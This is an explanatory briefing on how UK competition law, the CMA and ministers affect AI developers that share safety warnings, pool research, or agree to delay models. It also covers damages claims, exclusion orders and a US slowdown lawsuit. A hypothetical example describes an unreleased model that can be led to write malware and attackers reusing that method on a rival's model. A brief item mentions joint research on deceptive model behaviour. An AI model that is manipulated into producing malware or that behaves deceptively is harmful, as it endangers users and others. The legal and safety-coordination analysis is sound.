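The companies have done their self-assessment and now need to narrow it to the points that are holding them back. They have little doubt about sharing information about flaws in released models, or about joint work that leaves each company free to continue its own research. Their main doubt is whether a trustee can pass on an attack that one of them found in an unreleased model.

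#### Evidence of deterrence

Suppose Barlow, an AI company, discovers in May that a certain sequence of instructions makes its unreleased model write working malware. Its safety team suspects that other companies' models have the same weakness and drafts a warning. Barlow's lawyers hold the warning for seven weeks because of competition law, then allow it to be sent with the method removed. In July, criminals use the same method on the model of another company, Ashby. A dated record of these events would be strong evidence that competition law is holding back AI safety, unlike a chief executive's complaint, because it would connect a legal doubt to a specific delay and the delay to a specific harm.

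The developers should also check that competition law was the real obstacle. Barlow might have kept quiet to protect a trade secret or avoid bad publicity, and Croft might not trust the others' security. If so, a letter from the CMA would not remove the obstacle. Internal legal advice may be the clearest proof of why the work stopped, but sharing it could endanger the privilege that keeps it confidential. A project record showing when and why the work stopped would be safer to share.

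They will also have to explain why other companies are already cooperating. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. An official could reasonably ask why Ashby needs reassurance when larger rivals have gone ahead. Ashby might answer that those companies have bigger legal departments, or that they may have left out the exchanges that worry Ashby. Its answer would be more convincing if it could name an exchange that it had dropped.

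#### Choosing who asks

A single company can write to the CMA soonest, but it can describe only its own experience and draws attention to itself. The ABPI's case was stronger because several companies reported the same problem and the ABPI had already designed a solution. An AI industry body or safety organisation could do the same, and could collect each company's evidence separately so that competitors do not learn each other's launch plans while preparing the request.

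A government department can also ask the CMA for help. In its June 2026 guide for public authorities, the CMA invites officials to email its collaborations mailbox if perceived legal risk is hindering useful cooperation. Officials who contact the CMA about a competition issue should include the Competition Policy team at the Department for Business and Trade.

Government support would be most useful to the developers as evidence. NICE and the NHS could confirm the ABPI's account because they ran the approval process. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, might be able to confirm that the same attacks work on several companies' models and that warnings arrive too late.

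Officials could also bring the developers together to discuss the problem, if they take precautions. The CMA gives officials much the same advice on agendas and minutes as it gives companies, but if someone shares competitively sensitive information, the officials should object at once and end the meeting. Companies remain just as responsible for complying with the law when an official is present.

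#### Choosing what to ask for

A letter would probably be quickest, but it might only summarise the law. A sector guide would help every developer, including small ones that cannot afford much legal advice, though mostly with easy cases. A prioritisation statement would directly address the fear of investigation. It would also take the most work, because developers would have to draft a framework precise enough for the CMA to define the conduct it was tolerating.

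The developers should ask for a prioritisation statement on warnings about dangerous flaws and a short guide on safety research. The statement can be narrow, and it would cover the exchange that worries them most. Detailed guidance and a block exemption already exist for the research, so the guide should only need to explain how they apply to AI.

Whichever they choose, they should ask about a type of conduct that any developer could adopt. Asking whether the contract between Ashby, Barlow and Croft is lawful would be a request for legal advice, which the CMA has already ruled out giving.

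### Passing the priority tests

The CMA decides where to spend its effort by applying five tests, which the CMA sets out in its Annual Plan. The developers should address each of them:

1. Strategic significance: does the work fit the CMA's objectives and strategy? AI belongs to a priority sector. The developers should also explain how safer models would help British businesses and households.
2. Impact: how much good would the CMA's action do? A statement that any developer could use would do more than a letter to three companies. The number of flaws that earlier warnings could have fixed would help to show the scale.
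3. Best placed to act: is there a suitable alternative? Only the CMA can say what it will prioritise. But if the companies' real fear is an American lawsuit, they need an answer from someone else.
4. Resources: does the CMA have the capacity? Its day-to-day budget for 2026 to 2027 is £130.4 million, and much of its work, such as reviewing mergers, is not optional. A finished framework would save officials time.
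5. Risk: what could go wrong for the CMA? The obvious danger is that companies would use a safety scheme as cover for collusion, or to keep out start-ups. The CMA plans to target conduct that stops innovative firms from entering and growing, so open membership matters here.

To get a prioritisation statement, the developers need the CMA to apply the tests twice. It must first decide that their problem is worth its time, and then decide that investigating their conduct is not. In the combination therapies case, the CMA started by asking how likely the talks were to harm patients and the NHS, and found little strategic value in investigating them. It also gave significant weight to the benefit for patients.

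### A one-page request

A first email does not need the whole legal analysis. It has to persuade an official that the problem is real and that the CMA can do something about it. An industry body could write on the companies' behalf along these lines:

| Part of the request | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| Companies | Ashby, Barlow and Croft compete to sell general-purpose AI models in Britain. Their combined share is about 23%, or 38% if coding agents are a separate market. |
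| Sharing warnings | A trustee will pass on methods of attack and known fixes. It will remove the company's name, test scores and launch dates. Only clean teams will receive the warnings. |
| Research | The companies will pool data and test equipment to study deceptive behaviour in models. Each remains free to continue its own research and will use the results separately. |
| Limits | The companies will not discuss prices, customers, launch dates or computing capacity. Neither activity depends on a promise to delay a model. |
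| Problem | Barlow held back a warning for seven weeks because of competition law, and criminals then used the same method against Ashby's customers. Dated records are available. |
| Benefit | Customers get repaired models sooner. The AI Security Institute can comment on how often the same attack works on several models. |
| Self-assessment | The companies think both activities are lawful. Their main doubt concerns warnings about unreleased models. They also want to know how the guidance on research applies if coding agents are a separate market. |
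| Access for others | Any developer that meets the security rules can join the warning scheme on fair terms. The research group will publish the results that are safe to disclose. |
| Request | A prioritisation statement on warnings that pass through a trustee, and a short guide to joint safety research. The industry body asks for a meeting and can supply a draft framework. |

The line about delay has to be true. If the companies are still discussing a joint pause, leaving it out would mislead the CMA, and any assurance they obtained would be based on incomplete information. They should either drop the pause before they write to the CMA or disclose it and explain that the request does not cover it.

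The full framework can follow if the CMA is interested. The most important part would be a list of what the companies may exchange, like the ABPI's, which has eight items, including even the proposed date, venue and agenda of a meeting. The AI developers' list might include the type of model affected, the method of attack, how severe the result was and any fix that worked, but it should not include a catch-all such as "other relevant information".

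### What could go wrong

The most likely disappointment is that the CMA refuses to help or sends no useful reply. Its August 2025 guidance sets no deadline for answering. If it declines because it has other priorities, that is neither approval of the plan nor a finding that it is unlawful. Before writing to the CMA, the companies should decide what they will do if they hear nothing by a certain date. They could start by cooperating on flaws in released models, about which their lawyers are fairly confident, and keep the rest of the plan on hold.

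The CMA may also give a vague answer, as the universities and broadcasters found. Narrow questions reduce that risk. The CMA can truthfully reply "it depends" if the developers ask whether they can share safety information, but less easily if they ask whether a trustee may pass on one method of attack without a name, score or launch date.

The facts may change while the CMA is considering the request. A company could release the model in question, or a fourth large developer could join and raise the group's market share. The trustee might find that nobody can reproduce an attack without knowing more about the model that failed. The industry body should report such changes as they happen and word the framework so that it still applies afterwards. For example, a rule about "models not yet on sale" will last longer than one that names Barlow's March release.

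If the request succeeds, the CMA will almost certainly publish its response, because a guide or prioritisation statement works only if other firms can read it. The CMA published the ABPI's process and its list of permitted information in detail. The developers should therefore write a framework that they would be happy for competitors, customers and attackers to see. If they need to send commercial details or working attacks, they should put these in a separate confidential document. They should first read the CMA's *Transparency and disclosure* (2026), which introduced updated general guidance on how the CMA handles information. That guidance has been in effect since 23 July 2026.

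Finally, the developers would be confiding in an authority that has other reasons to watch their industry. Under newer powers, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then impose rules on its conduct. It has done so for Google in search and for Apple and Google in mobile platforms. By March 2026 it was proposing rules on how Google uses publishers' content in AI-generated answers, and it was watching the spread of AI on phones. Another issue of Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reported that the CMA would investigate Microsoft's business software.

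A scheme that included Google DeepMind could easily produce documents that interest the officials who regulate Google. The companies should ask at the start whether those officials could see or use what they send. Until they have a clear answer, they should assume that anything in the email could reach another team. The one-page request is fairly safe because it contains market shares and a description of the scheme but nothing about how any company's next model performs. The CMA's April 2026 draft disclosure guidance covers its digital markets work, which also has its own guidance, so the companies' lawyers would need to read both.

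## What the CMA's comfort covers and what it leaves exposed

If the CMA agrees to the developers' request and publishes a prioritisation statement on warnings about dangerous flaws, the boards of Ashby, Barlow and Croft will want to know which of their legal risks have become smaller. The statement would describe only the CMA's enforcement plans in the UK, so it would help most with the risks that the CMA itself controls.

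### Investigation and fines by the CMA

The CMA can investigate whenever it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and a prioritisation statement does not remove that power. But it is unlikely to investigate companies that keep to the statement's conditions, because it has said publicly that it would rather use its staff on other work.

The statement is non-binding, meaning that the CMA has not decided whether the conduct is lawful and can reconsider. It might do so if the developers had left something out of their request, if the trustee began passing on launch dates, or if a fourth large developer joined. A complaint from an excluded start-up could also supply new evidence, a court judgment could change the law, or the CMA could change its priorities.

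The CMA can withdraw a promise not to fine, like the one in the WWF-UK guidance, only for the future, so it is worth more than a promise about priorities. The CMA's statement for the drug companies covered investigations, not fines. If the AI developers got similar wording and the CMA changed its mind after six months, they would have no express protection for the warnings they had already shared. They should therefore ask for a promise on fines as well.

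Without one, they would have two arguments for avoiding or reducing a fine. The Competition Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, and a company that had followed a CMA statement closely could argue that its breach was neither. The CMA also treats genuine uncertainty about the law as a reason to reduce a fine.

*Schenker* (2013) weakens the first argument. Some Austrian freight companies had relied on their lawyers' advice and a national court's ruling that their agreement was permissible. Both were wrong, and the EU Court of Justice held that neither excused the companies from a fine. UK courts usually follow EU competition judgments from before 2021, although they can depart from them.

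### Whether a court would hold the CMA to its word

A company could also argue that it had a "legitimate expectation". Under this doctrine, a court can sometimes hold a public body to a promise, or at least require the body to consult people before breaking it. In a 1989 tax case, *MFK Underwriting*, the High Court held that the promise must be clear and unqualified, and that a taxpayer who seeks a ruling must first disclose everything relevant. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that a severely disabled woman could stay in her care home for life, partly because the promise was specific and made to only a few people.

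The CMA's promise on fines to WWF-UK and the supermarkets fits that description quite well. "Does not expect to take enforcement action" is weaker because it is a forecast. A prioritisation statement should give firms a fair argument that the CMA must follow the statement until withdrawing it, and that the CMA should not punish them for relying on it in the meantime. But it gives them little basis for insisting that the policy be permanent. Neither a general guide nor an "it depends" letter contains a promise.

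The closest UK case on a competition authority's assurances is *Gallaher*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2018. Several companies had settled a tobacco pricing case with the OFT, which mistakenly assured one of them, TM Retail, that it would benefit if other companies appealed successfully. When others did, the OFT repaid TM Retail's fine. Gallaher and Somerfield, which had settled without that assurance, asked for the same treatment. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the OFT did not have to repeat its mistake at public expense.

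TM Retail therefore benefited from having its own assurance, which the other companies could not rely on. Ashby should ensure that any assurance names it or clearly covers companies in its position. Treating the CMA's answer to someone else as a precedent would also be unwise. Cardell cites a 2020 tribunal judgment that even the CMA's formal merger decisions are not precedents, because each depends on its own facts. An informal view based on facts the CMA has not checked should carry even less weight.

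No court seems to have decided whether a firm can rely on the CMA's informal guidance about a collaboration. A developer that had disclosed everything and kept to the conditions would probably have a good case against a fine for its past conduct, and could appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal on that basis. But its case would rest on a legitimate expectation, which can be enforced only against the body that created it, so it would not help against a customer's claim for damages.

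### Sector regulators

The CMA shares its powers under the Competition Act with industry regulators, including Ofcom for broadcasting, electronic communications and post, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for financial services. The CMA would normally handle a project on general-purpose models, but the FCA might take an interest if Ashby and Barlow agreed how to test AI agents that manage bank customers' money.

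The CMA's assurance doesn't bind these regulators. But the CMA and the regulators must consult each other and share information, and the CMA can usually take over a case from a regulator. The FCA would probably talk to the CMA before pursuing conduct that the CMA had just tolerated. If a project is clearly within a regulator's industry, the developers should ask for a joint view. In her letter about television, Cardell offered possible help from the CMA "together with Ofcom", which gives some support for such a request.

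### Directors and staff

A court can disqualify a director over a breach of competition law only if it finds that the company broke the law and that the director's conduct makes them unfit to manage a company. Directors who did not know about the breach but should have can also be found unfit. Only the CMA and the sector regulators can apply for this kind of order. The CMA's comfort is therefore good protection, particularly if it includes a promise not to seek disqualification. A prioritisation statement also helps, though less directly, because the CMA could hardly build a case against a director without first investigating.

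The criminal cartel offence applies to people who agree that competitors will do certain things, such as fix prices or limit supply or production. Warnings about flaws do not fit this description, but an agreement to withhold new models might. The Serious Fraud Office can also prosecute the offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and a CMA assurance does not bind that office.

Asking the CMA for a view can itself protect staff. An individual has a defence if, when making the agreement, they did not intend to conceal its nature from the CMA. They also have a defence if they took reasonable steps beforehand to disclose it to a lawyer for advice. An engineer whose company had described the whole plan to the CMA would have strong evidence for the first defence, even if the CMA never replied.

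### Claims for damages

Customers and competitors can sue in the High Court or the Competition Appeal Tribunal without waiting for the CMA. If the CMA has formally found a breach, the court must accept that finding once the time for appeals is over. The judge can consider a favourable informal view as evidence, but is not bound by it and must decide the case on what both sides prove.

The House of Lords took this approach in *Crehan* (2006), a dispute about a pub tenant's obligation to buy beer from particular suppliers. The European Commission had concluded in other cases that such agreements closed off the UK beer market, but the trial judge disagreed after hearing the evidence. The House of Lords held that he was entitled to disagree, even though the Commission had issued formal decisions rather than informal views.

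The card fee cases show that claimants can sue even after a regulator drops a case. In 2015, the CMA closed its investigation into fees set by Mastercard and Visa because the case was no longer a priority. Supermarkets continued with their own claims, and in 2020 the Supreme Court held that the fees restricted competition.

Small companies can sue too. In *Socrates* (2017), a training company challenged the Law Society's quality scheme for conveyancing solicitors, which required them to take some of their training from the Law Society. The Competition Appeal Tribunal found that this requirement had broken competition law. A start-up could bring a similar claim if the developers' testing standard forced it to buy tests from a laboratory the developers had chosen.

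The CMA's view could still help defend such a case. If the CMA explained why the trustee and clean teams made the exchange safe, a judge might find the reasoning persuasive. But a claimant could call an expert to say that the attack reports revealed more than the CMA had realised. The CMA would also have published a description of the scheme, which would help a claimant draft a claim.

A claimant normally recovers only its loss. According to JD Supra, the 2024 changes to competition law allowed exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, in private claims. They remain unavailable in collective claims.

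#### Opt-out collective claims

In a collective claim, one representative sues for many people or businesses with similar losses. If the Competition Appeal Tribunal allows the claim to proceed on an opt-out basis, the claim includes every UK-based member of the defined group unless they ask to leave.

Suppose the developers delayed a model for two months, and 40,000 British businesses were each paying £1,000 a month for their services. If the delay reduced the value of those services by 5%, each business lost £100, too little to justify a lawsuit, but together they lost £4 million. A claimant can generally recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

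The Tribunal must certify the claim first, and large claims can settle for far less than their earlier value. A claim against Mastercard on behalf of about 46 million people once stood at £14 billion and settled for £200 million in 2025. The rules may also change. In *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026), a consultation document from January, the UK government promised separate proposals on opt-out claims after an earlier call for evidence.

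A claim over shared warnings about flaws seems unlikely to succeed, because customers would struggle to show that faster repairs had harmed them. Jointly delaying a release is much riskier, because every customer can point to the same product they did not get.

### An agreement that nobody can enforce

A prohibited agreement is void from the start, even if the CMA promises to take no action. Only an exemption or an exclusion can make an otherwise prohibited agreement valid.

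This could matter if the developers fell out. Suppose Barlow receives two years of results from the joint research and then refuses to hand over its own. Croft sues, and Barlow argues that the contract was unlawful all along. A judge would have to consider that argument even if Barlow had signed the request to the CMA. If the contract is void, the court can't enforce it, however opportunistic Barlow looks. Croft can best protect itself by making sure the contract meets the conditions of the research block exemption and by having results exchanged every month rather than at the end.

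### Small agreements

Companies whose combined annual turnover is no more than £20 million have immunity from fines for agreements between them, whether or not the CMA has given them comfort. This threshold comes from the *Competition Act 1998 (Small Agreements and Conduct of Minor Significance) Regulations 2000* as they stood in June 2024. Ministers can change it, so companies should check the current figure before relying on it.

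Turnover means sales of the company's ordinary products and services, after deducting rebates and VAT. The Regulations do not limit it to sales in the UK. If a company belongs to a group, the group's external sales count as well. Money from investors does not count as turnover, so a start-up that has raised £100 million could still qualify if it has sold very little.

Two independent British start-ups with sales of £6 million and £9 million, £15 million in total, would qualify. If a third company with sales of £10 million joined, the total would rise to £25 million and none of them would have the immunity. A start-up therefore does not get the immunity for an agreement with a large developer, however small the start-up is. If a trade association is a party, the turnover of all its members counts.

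The relevant accounts are those for the business year that ended in the calendar year before the breach. If the two start-ups' accounts run to 31 March, the relevant sales for a breach in November 2027 would be those in the year to 31 March 2026. This delay helps companies that are growing quickly.

The immunity doesn't cover price fixing, which the Act defines as restricting a party's freedom to set its own prices. It might cover a promise to delay a model, although such a promise probably restricts competition by object. The CMA can withdraw the immunity after an investigation if it thinks the agreement is likely to break the law. The withdrawal can take effect only from a future date, and the CMA must consider how long the parties need to correct the problem.

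For two British start-ups that want to exchange warnings, this protection from fines is better than any written assurance the CMA is likely to give them, and they don't have to ask for it. They could still face claims for damages, their contract could be unenforceable, and their directors could be disqualified.

### Agreements made abroad

Many of the companies a British developer might work with are American, and the parties may make and carry out their agreement in California. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* brought such agreements within the Chapter I prohibition if their likely effect on UK trade is immediate, substantial and foreseeable. Reed Smith notes that the wider rule applies to agreements made after 1 January 2025.

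The agreement must also have the object or effect of restricting competition within the UK. A purely American agreement to exchange warnings would probably have neither. A promise by two Californian companies to withhold a model from all their customers for 60 days could, because British businesses would lose access too. Whether the effect was substantial would depend on how many British businesses wanted that model and what else they could buy.

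Delaying training is harder to classify. It might not affect British customers until a year later, so the companies could argue that the effect was not immediate. They would have to deal with the EU Court of Justice's 2017 *Intel* judgment, which applied a test with the same three elements. Intel had paid the computer maker Lenovo to delay or cancel laptops that used a competitor's chips. Lenovo was to receive Intel's chips in China, but the Court held that the EU could act because the strategy was to keep those laptops off the market everywhere, including Europe. A British court might reason similarly about a worldwide pause in training, although nobody seems to have tested the new UK rule on one.

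### The European Commission and American courts

The CMA can give a view only on UK law. Until the end of 2020 it also applied EU competition law, so its short-form process accepted questions about both. The European Commission can investigate an agreement between British companies if it affects trade between EU countries, whatever the CMA thinks of it. The Commission has its own process for giving guidance on new questions and issued two guidance letters in July 2025, so developers that sell across Europe could ask it separately.

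Kyle (2026), the business secretary, announced that the UK and the EU had signed a competition cooperation agreement on 25 February 2026. The EU published the text in its Official Journal on 19 October, according to InfoEUROPA's *Acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y Gran Bretaña normas de competencia* (2026). The agreement is meant to help the CMA, the Commission and national authorities coordinate similar cases and share information about cross-border investigations.

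Kyle did not mention any duty for the CMA and the European Commission to recognise each other's decisions or assurances. In practice, their officials are more likely to discuss the same conduct, which could avoid some duplicated work. It also makes it riskier for the developers to give the two authorities different accounts of a project. The developers should ask the CMA how it would treat their confidential material if the Commission took an interest.

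American courts have even less reason to follow the CMA. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), London reinsurers, supported by the British government, told the US Supreme Court that British law permitted the conduct that American states and private claimants were suing them over. The Court allowed the claims to proceed because British law did not require the conduct, so the companies could have obeyed both countries' laws. The same reasoning would apply to a safety project that the CMA tolerated but did not require. Even a favourable letter from the US Department of Justice states only what the Department intends to do, and does not stop a customer from suing.

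### The lawsuit against four AI companies

A case in California shows how quickly private claimants can act. On 18 September 2026, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini in the United States.

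The claimants allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his call for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They also rely on the July statement by AI company employees, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

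They claim that a slowdown will harm them by making their subscriptions less valuable. They object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the next day. Before the lawsuit, Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman had said OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for one. That difference could be awkward for the defendants, because the claimants can cite Amodei's essay to show the companies knew about the legal risk. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a formal answer from the companies or a ruling on the claim.

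The claimants face serious obstacles. They must persuade the court that four public statements amount to an agreement, not just similar opinions or an appeal to the government. They also sued six days after those statements, when it would have been hard to identify a model that had been delayed. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge dismissed the antitrust claim in another case, in which ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over OpenAI's use of its cloud computing.

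If the claimants prove an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public from unsafe buildings. The court held that the association could not justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Successful claimants in American antitrust cases can recover three times their loss.

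The four subscribers did not need an enforcer's permission or support to file their claim, and they could still have filed it if the CMA had approved the slowdown in writing. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging".

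### The risks in order of protection

The table assumes that the developers told the CMA everything relevant and have kept to its conditions.

| Risk | Protection from a favourable CMA view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CMA fines, with an express promise | Strong | The CMA would have to break a specific promise, and the company could appeal. |
| CMA investigation | Good, but temporary | The CMA can change its view if the facts, the law or its priorities change. |
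| Disqualification of directors | Good | Only the CMA or a sector regulator can apply for an order. |
| CMA fines, without an express promise | Moderate | The company can argue that it relied on the CMA's view, but might lose. |
| Prosecution of staff | Moderate | Openness with the CMA supports a defence, but the Serious Fraud Office makes its own decisions. |
| Action by a sector regulator | Limited | The regulator must consult the CMA but has not promised anything. |
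| Damages claims in the UK, including collective claims | Weak | A court can treat the CMA's view as evidence but does not have to follow it. |
| An unenforceable agreement | Weak | A court decides for itself whether the agreement is void. |
| Action by the European Commission | None | The Commission applies EU law, on which the CMA gives no view. |
| Lawsuits in the United States | None | American courts apply American law, and customers can sue without an enforcer. |

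## Protection that only ministers, Parliament or a block exemption can give

The CMA's comfort still leaves Ashby, Barlow and Croft with risks, such as claims for damages, that they can remove only if their agreement is lawful. They could rely on section 9, but might not know whether the agreement met its conditions until a court ruled. The government can give them more certainty by making an exclusion order, passing a law that requires the conduct, or adding a new block exemption.

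### Exclusion orders

Schedule 3 to the *Competition Act 1998* allows the Secretary of State, in practice the business secretary, to make an order excluding an agreement or a type of agreement from the Chapter I prohibition. The minister must be satisfied that there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The minister can limit the order to certain circumstances, and can backdate it so that the law treats the prohibition as never having applied. Parliament does not have to approve an order in advance, but either House can vote to annul it.

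The law firm Simmons & Simmons noted in *Panic at the pumps* (2021) that ministers rarely use this power. Ministers made six orders during the pandemic in 2020, covering groceries, dairy produce, health services and ferries to the Isle of Wight.

A later case shows how quickly an order can be made. In September 2021, high gas prices led CF Fertilisers, the main UK supplier of commercial carbon dioxide, to stop production. Food processors, hospitals and the nuclear industry all needed the gas. The government paid the company to restart for three weeks, and told it and its three distributors to find a longer-term solution. To do that, they had to discuss prices, volumes and customers.

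The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy announced on 1 October that it intended to make an order, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion)* (2021). It consulted the companies but held no formal consultation. The order took effect on 15 November and was backdated to 30 September to cover the talks. The department accepted that the companies would learn how their competitors operated, but thought a shortage would be much worse.

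*The Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021* was narrow. The companies could share purchase prices for only 13 days. After that, the distributors could coordinate deliveries and report shortages, but could not discuss costs or prices. They had to notify the minister of each agreement within 14 days, and the minister had to publish a register. The order expired on 31 January 2022.

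Other orders have dealt with longer-term problems. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2007* let defence companies work together on guided weapons and the technology behind them, including software, to protect the UK's essential security interests. Each company needed a government contract that made it a member of the team working on these weapons. Ministers revoked the order through *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) (Revocation) Order 2011*.

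*The Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021* let the Premier League renew its television deals for three seasons without an auction. Ministers accepted that there were exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy for this, so a serious danger from AI should be able to meet the same test.

The best precedent for AI is probably *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012*, which protects an agreement between the government and the petroleum industry about supplying fuel in an emergency. Simmons & Simmons reported that ministers activated the existing plan when petrol stations ran short in September 2021. Companies could then share information to get fuel to the places that needed it most, without ministers having to make a new order. AI developers could ask for a similar standing order that would take effect only if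 the government confirmed a severe danger.

### Conduct that the law requires

The prohibition also does not apply to an agreement to the extent that companies make it to comply with a legal requirement. The requirement must have legal force in the UK, and can come from regulations as well as an Act of Parliament. Companies do not apply for this exclusion. If someone challenges their agreement, a court decides whether the law required it.

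The words "to the extent" limit this protection. If Parliament required a 30-day safety test before release, the developers could not use that law to defend an agreement to wait 60 days. A law that allowed them to cooperate but did not require it would not give them a defence either.

There seems to be no well-known case of competitors relying on this exclusion for a joint project, perhaps partly because a clear legal duty often makes an agreement unnecessary. In its June 2026 guide for public authorities, the CMA advises officials who want a particular result from an industry to consider a legal requirement, and gives the example of a minimum price for a harmful product. Scotland has had a legal minimum price for alcohol since 2018, so shops there do not need to agree on one.

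Legislation is slow, though. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill entered Parliament in November 2025, and a year later the government was still promising to pass it.

#### The government's position on AI legislation

The UK has no law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, called for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also identified gaps in the government's powers, including the lack of any power to demand access to models or stop their release.

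On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that this international agreement would come before any dedicated UK law.

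On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

Cybersecurity may be a partial exception. On 19 October, the government proposed an amendment to the cyber bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Detailed regulations would follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), who criticises the amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would let the government inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. If regulations required a test, developers could rely on the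 legal-requirement exclusion for the cooperation needed to carry it out.

The Manchester Compact could also provide grounds for an exclusion. Under the *Competition Act 1998*, the business secretary can exclude agreements from the prohibition if they think it appropriate to avoid a conflict with the UK's international obligations. This is an easier test to meet than exceptional and compelling reasons. But the compact would have to create a real obligation, and a statement of shared principles probably would not.

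### A new block exemption

A new block exemption would suit cooperation that is useful, common and fairly predictable. The business secretary makes block exemptions by order under section 6 of the Act, on the CMA's recommendation, and only for agreements likely to meet the conditions in section 9.

The latest example is the technology licensing order. The CMA opened a consultation on it on 14 March 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Competition Act (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption Order) enters into force*). The government then consulted on a draft and made almost no changes (Department for Business and Trade, *Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026 government response*). The order came into force more than 13 months after the CMA's consultation opened.

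That order replaced an older exemption, so officials had a text to work from. An exemption for AI safety would probably take longer, because the CMA would first need evidence of how developers share warnings and whether customers benefit. The CMA would also have to define a safety warning narrowly enough to exclude news about a competitor's next product. An exemption for agreed delays is much less likely, because the CMA would struggle to show that such agreements usually meet section 9.

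### When the government brings competitors together

A minister's invitation to discuss a project does not change the law, though it may make companies feel safer. The carbon dioxide companies held their talks with the government's agreement, but ministers still thought an exclusion order was necessary.

To make the discussion itself safer, the CMA recommends that officials set a clear agenda, say in advance that they will take thorough minutes, and give participants the CMA's advice on competitively sensitive information. Officials should remind companies not to share such information in the meeting or in messages beforehand.

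Officials also have to be careful with what companies tell them privately, because competitors can restrict competition by exchanging information through a public authority, just as they can through a private intermediary. If officials are unsure whether information is sensitive, the CMA tells them not to disclose it, or to get legal advice first.

A public authority that sells goods or services usually has to obey competition law. A government laboratory that charged developers for testing might therefore need its own legal advice. If it competed with private laboratories, it would have to be especially careful with information about them.

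Meetings would be most difficult when ministers asked developers to agree to something. The CMA accepts that voluntary agreements can be lawful, but warns officials to take particular care if companies would coordinate on something they normally compete on. Ashby, Barlow and Croft would clearly be doing so if ministers asked them all to delay their next models and they agreed.

### The AI Security Institute as an intermediary

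The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) could do much of the work that the developers planned to give a trustee. The Prime Minister's Office has already offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluations.

Suppose Barlow gives AISI an unreleased model, and AISI finds a sequence of instructions that makes the model write malware. AISI could send Barlow the full results, then try the same attack on the other companies' models. If the attack also worked on Ashby's model, AISI could explain it to Ashby without mentioning Barlow, its score or its March launch, and Barlow would not have to contact a competitor.

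AISI could also help smaller developers by publishing general findings, such as how often the same attack works on several companies' models. A private trustee could pass on reports, but to check them it would need technical staff and the companies' permission.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. AISI cannot make a company hand over a model before release, disclose an incident or follow its advice. A developer that feared its results would reach a competitor could stop taking part.

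AISI cannot protect companies from competition law either. If AISI told Ashby privately that its model was too dangerous to release, and Ashby decided to wait, there would be no agreement with a competitor. If AISI also told Ashby that Barlow and Croft had promised to wait, and Ashby then did the same, a court might find that the three had coordinated through AISI. AISI should therefore give each company advice about its own model and never report what the others intend to do.

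The same approach could work for a testing standard. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. If each developer decided for itself to follow them, the companies would need no agreement with one another. They would need to avoid promising each other to adopt the standards, or deciding together what happens to a model that fails.

### How much protection safety cooperation deserves

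Specialists disagree about whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most of the debate is American, and much of it concerns the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US Senate on 23 July 2026. The bill would let companies share information about severe AI risks, such as help with making biological weapons or a loss of human control. They could also agree to delay training or releasing a model. They would not need the Justice Department's permission to do so, but would first have to notify it of the danger and the planned limits.

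If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

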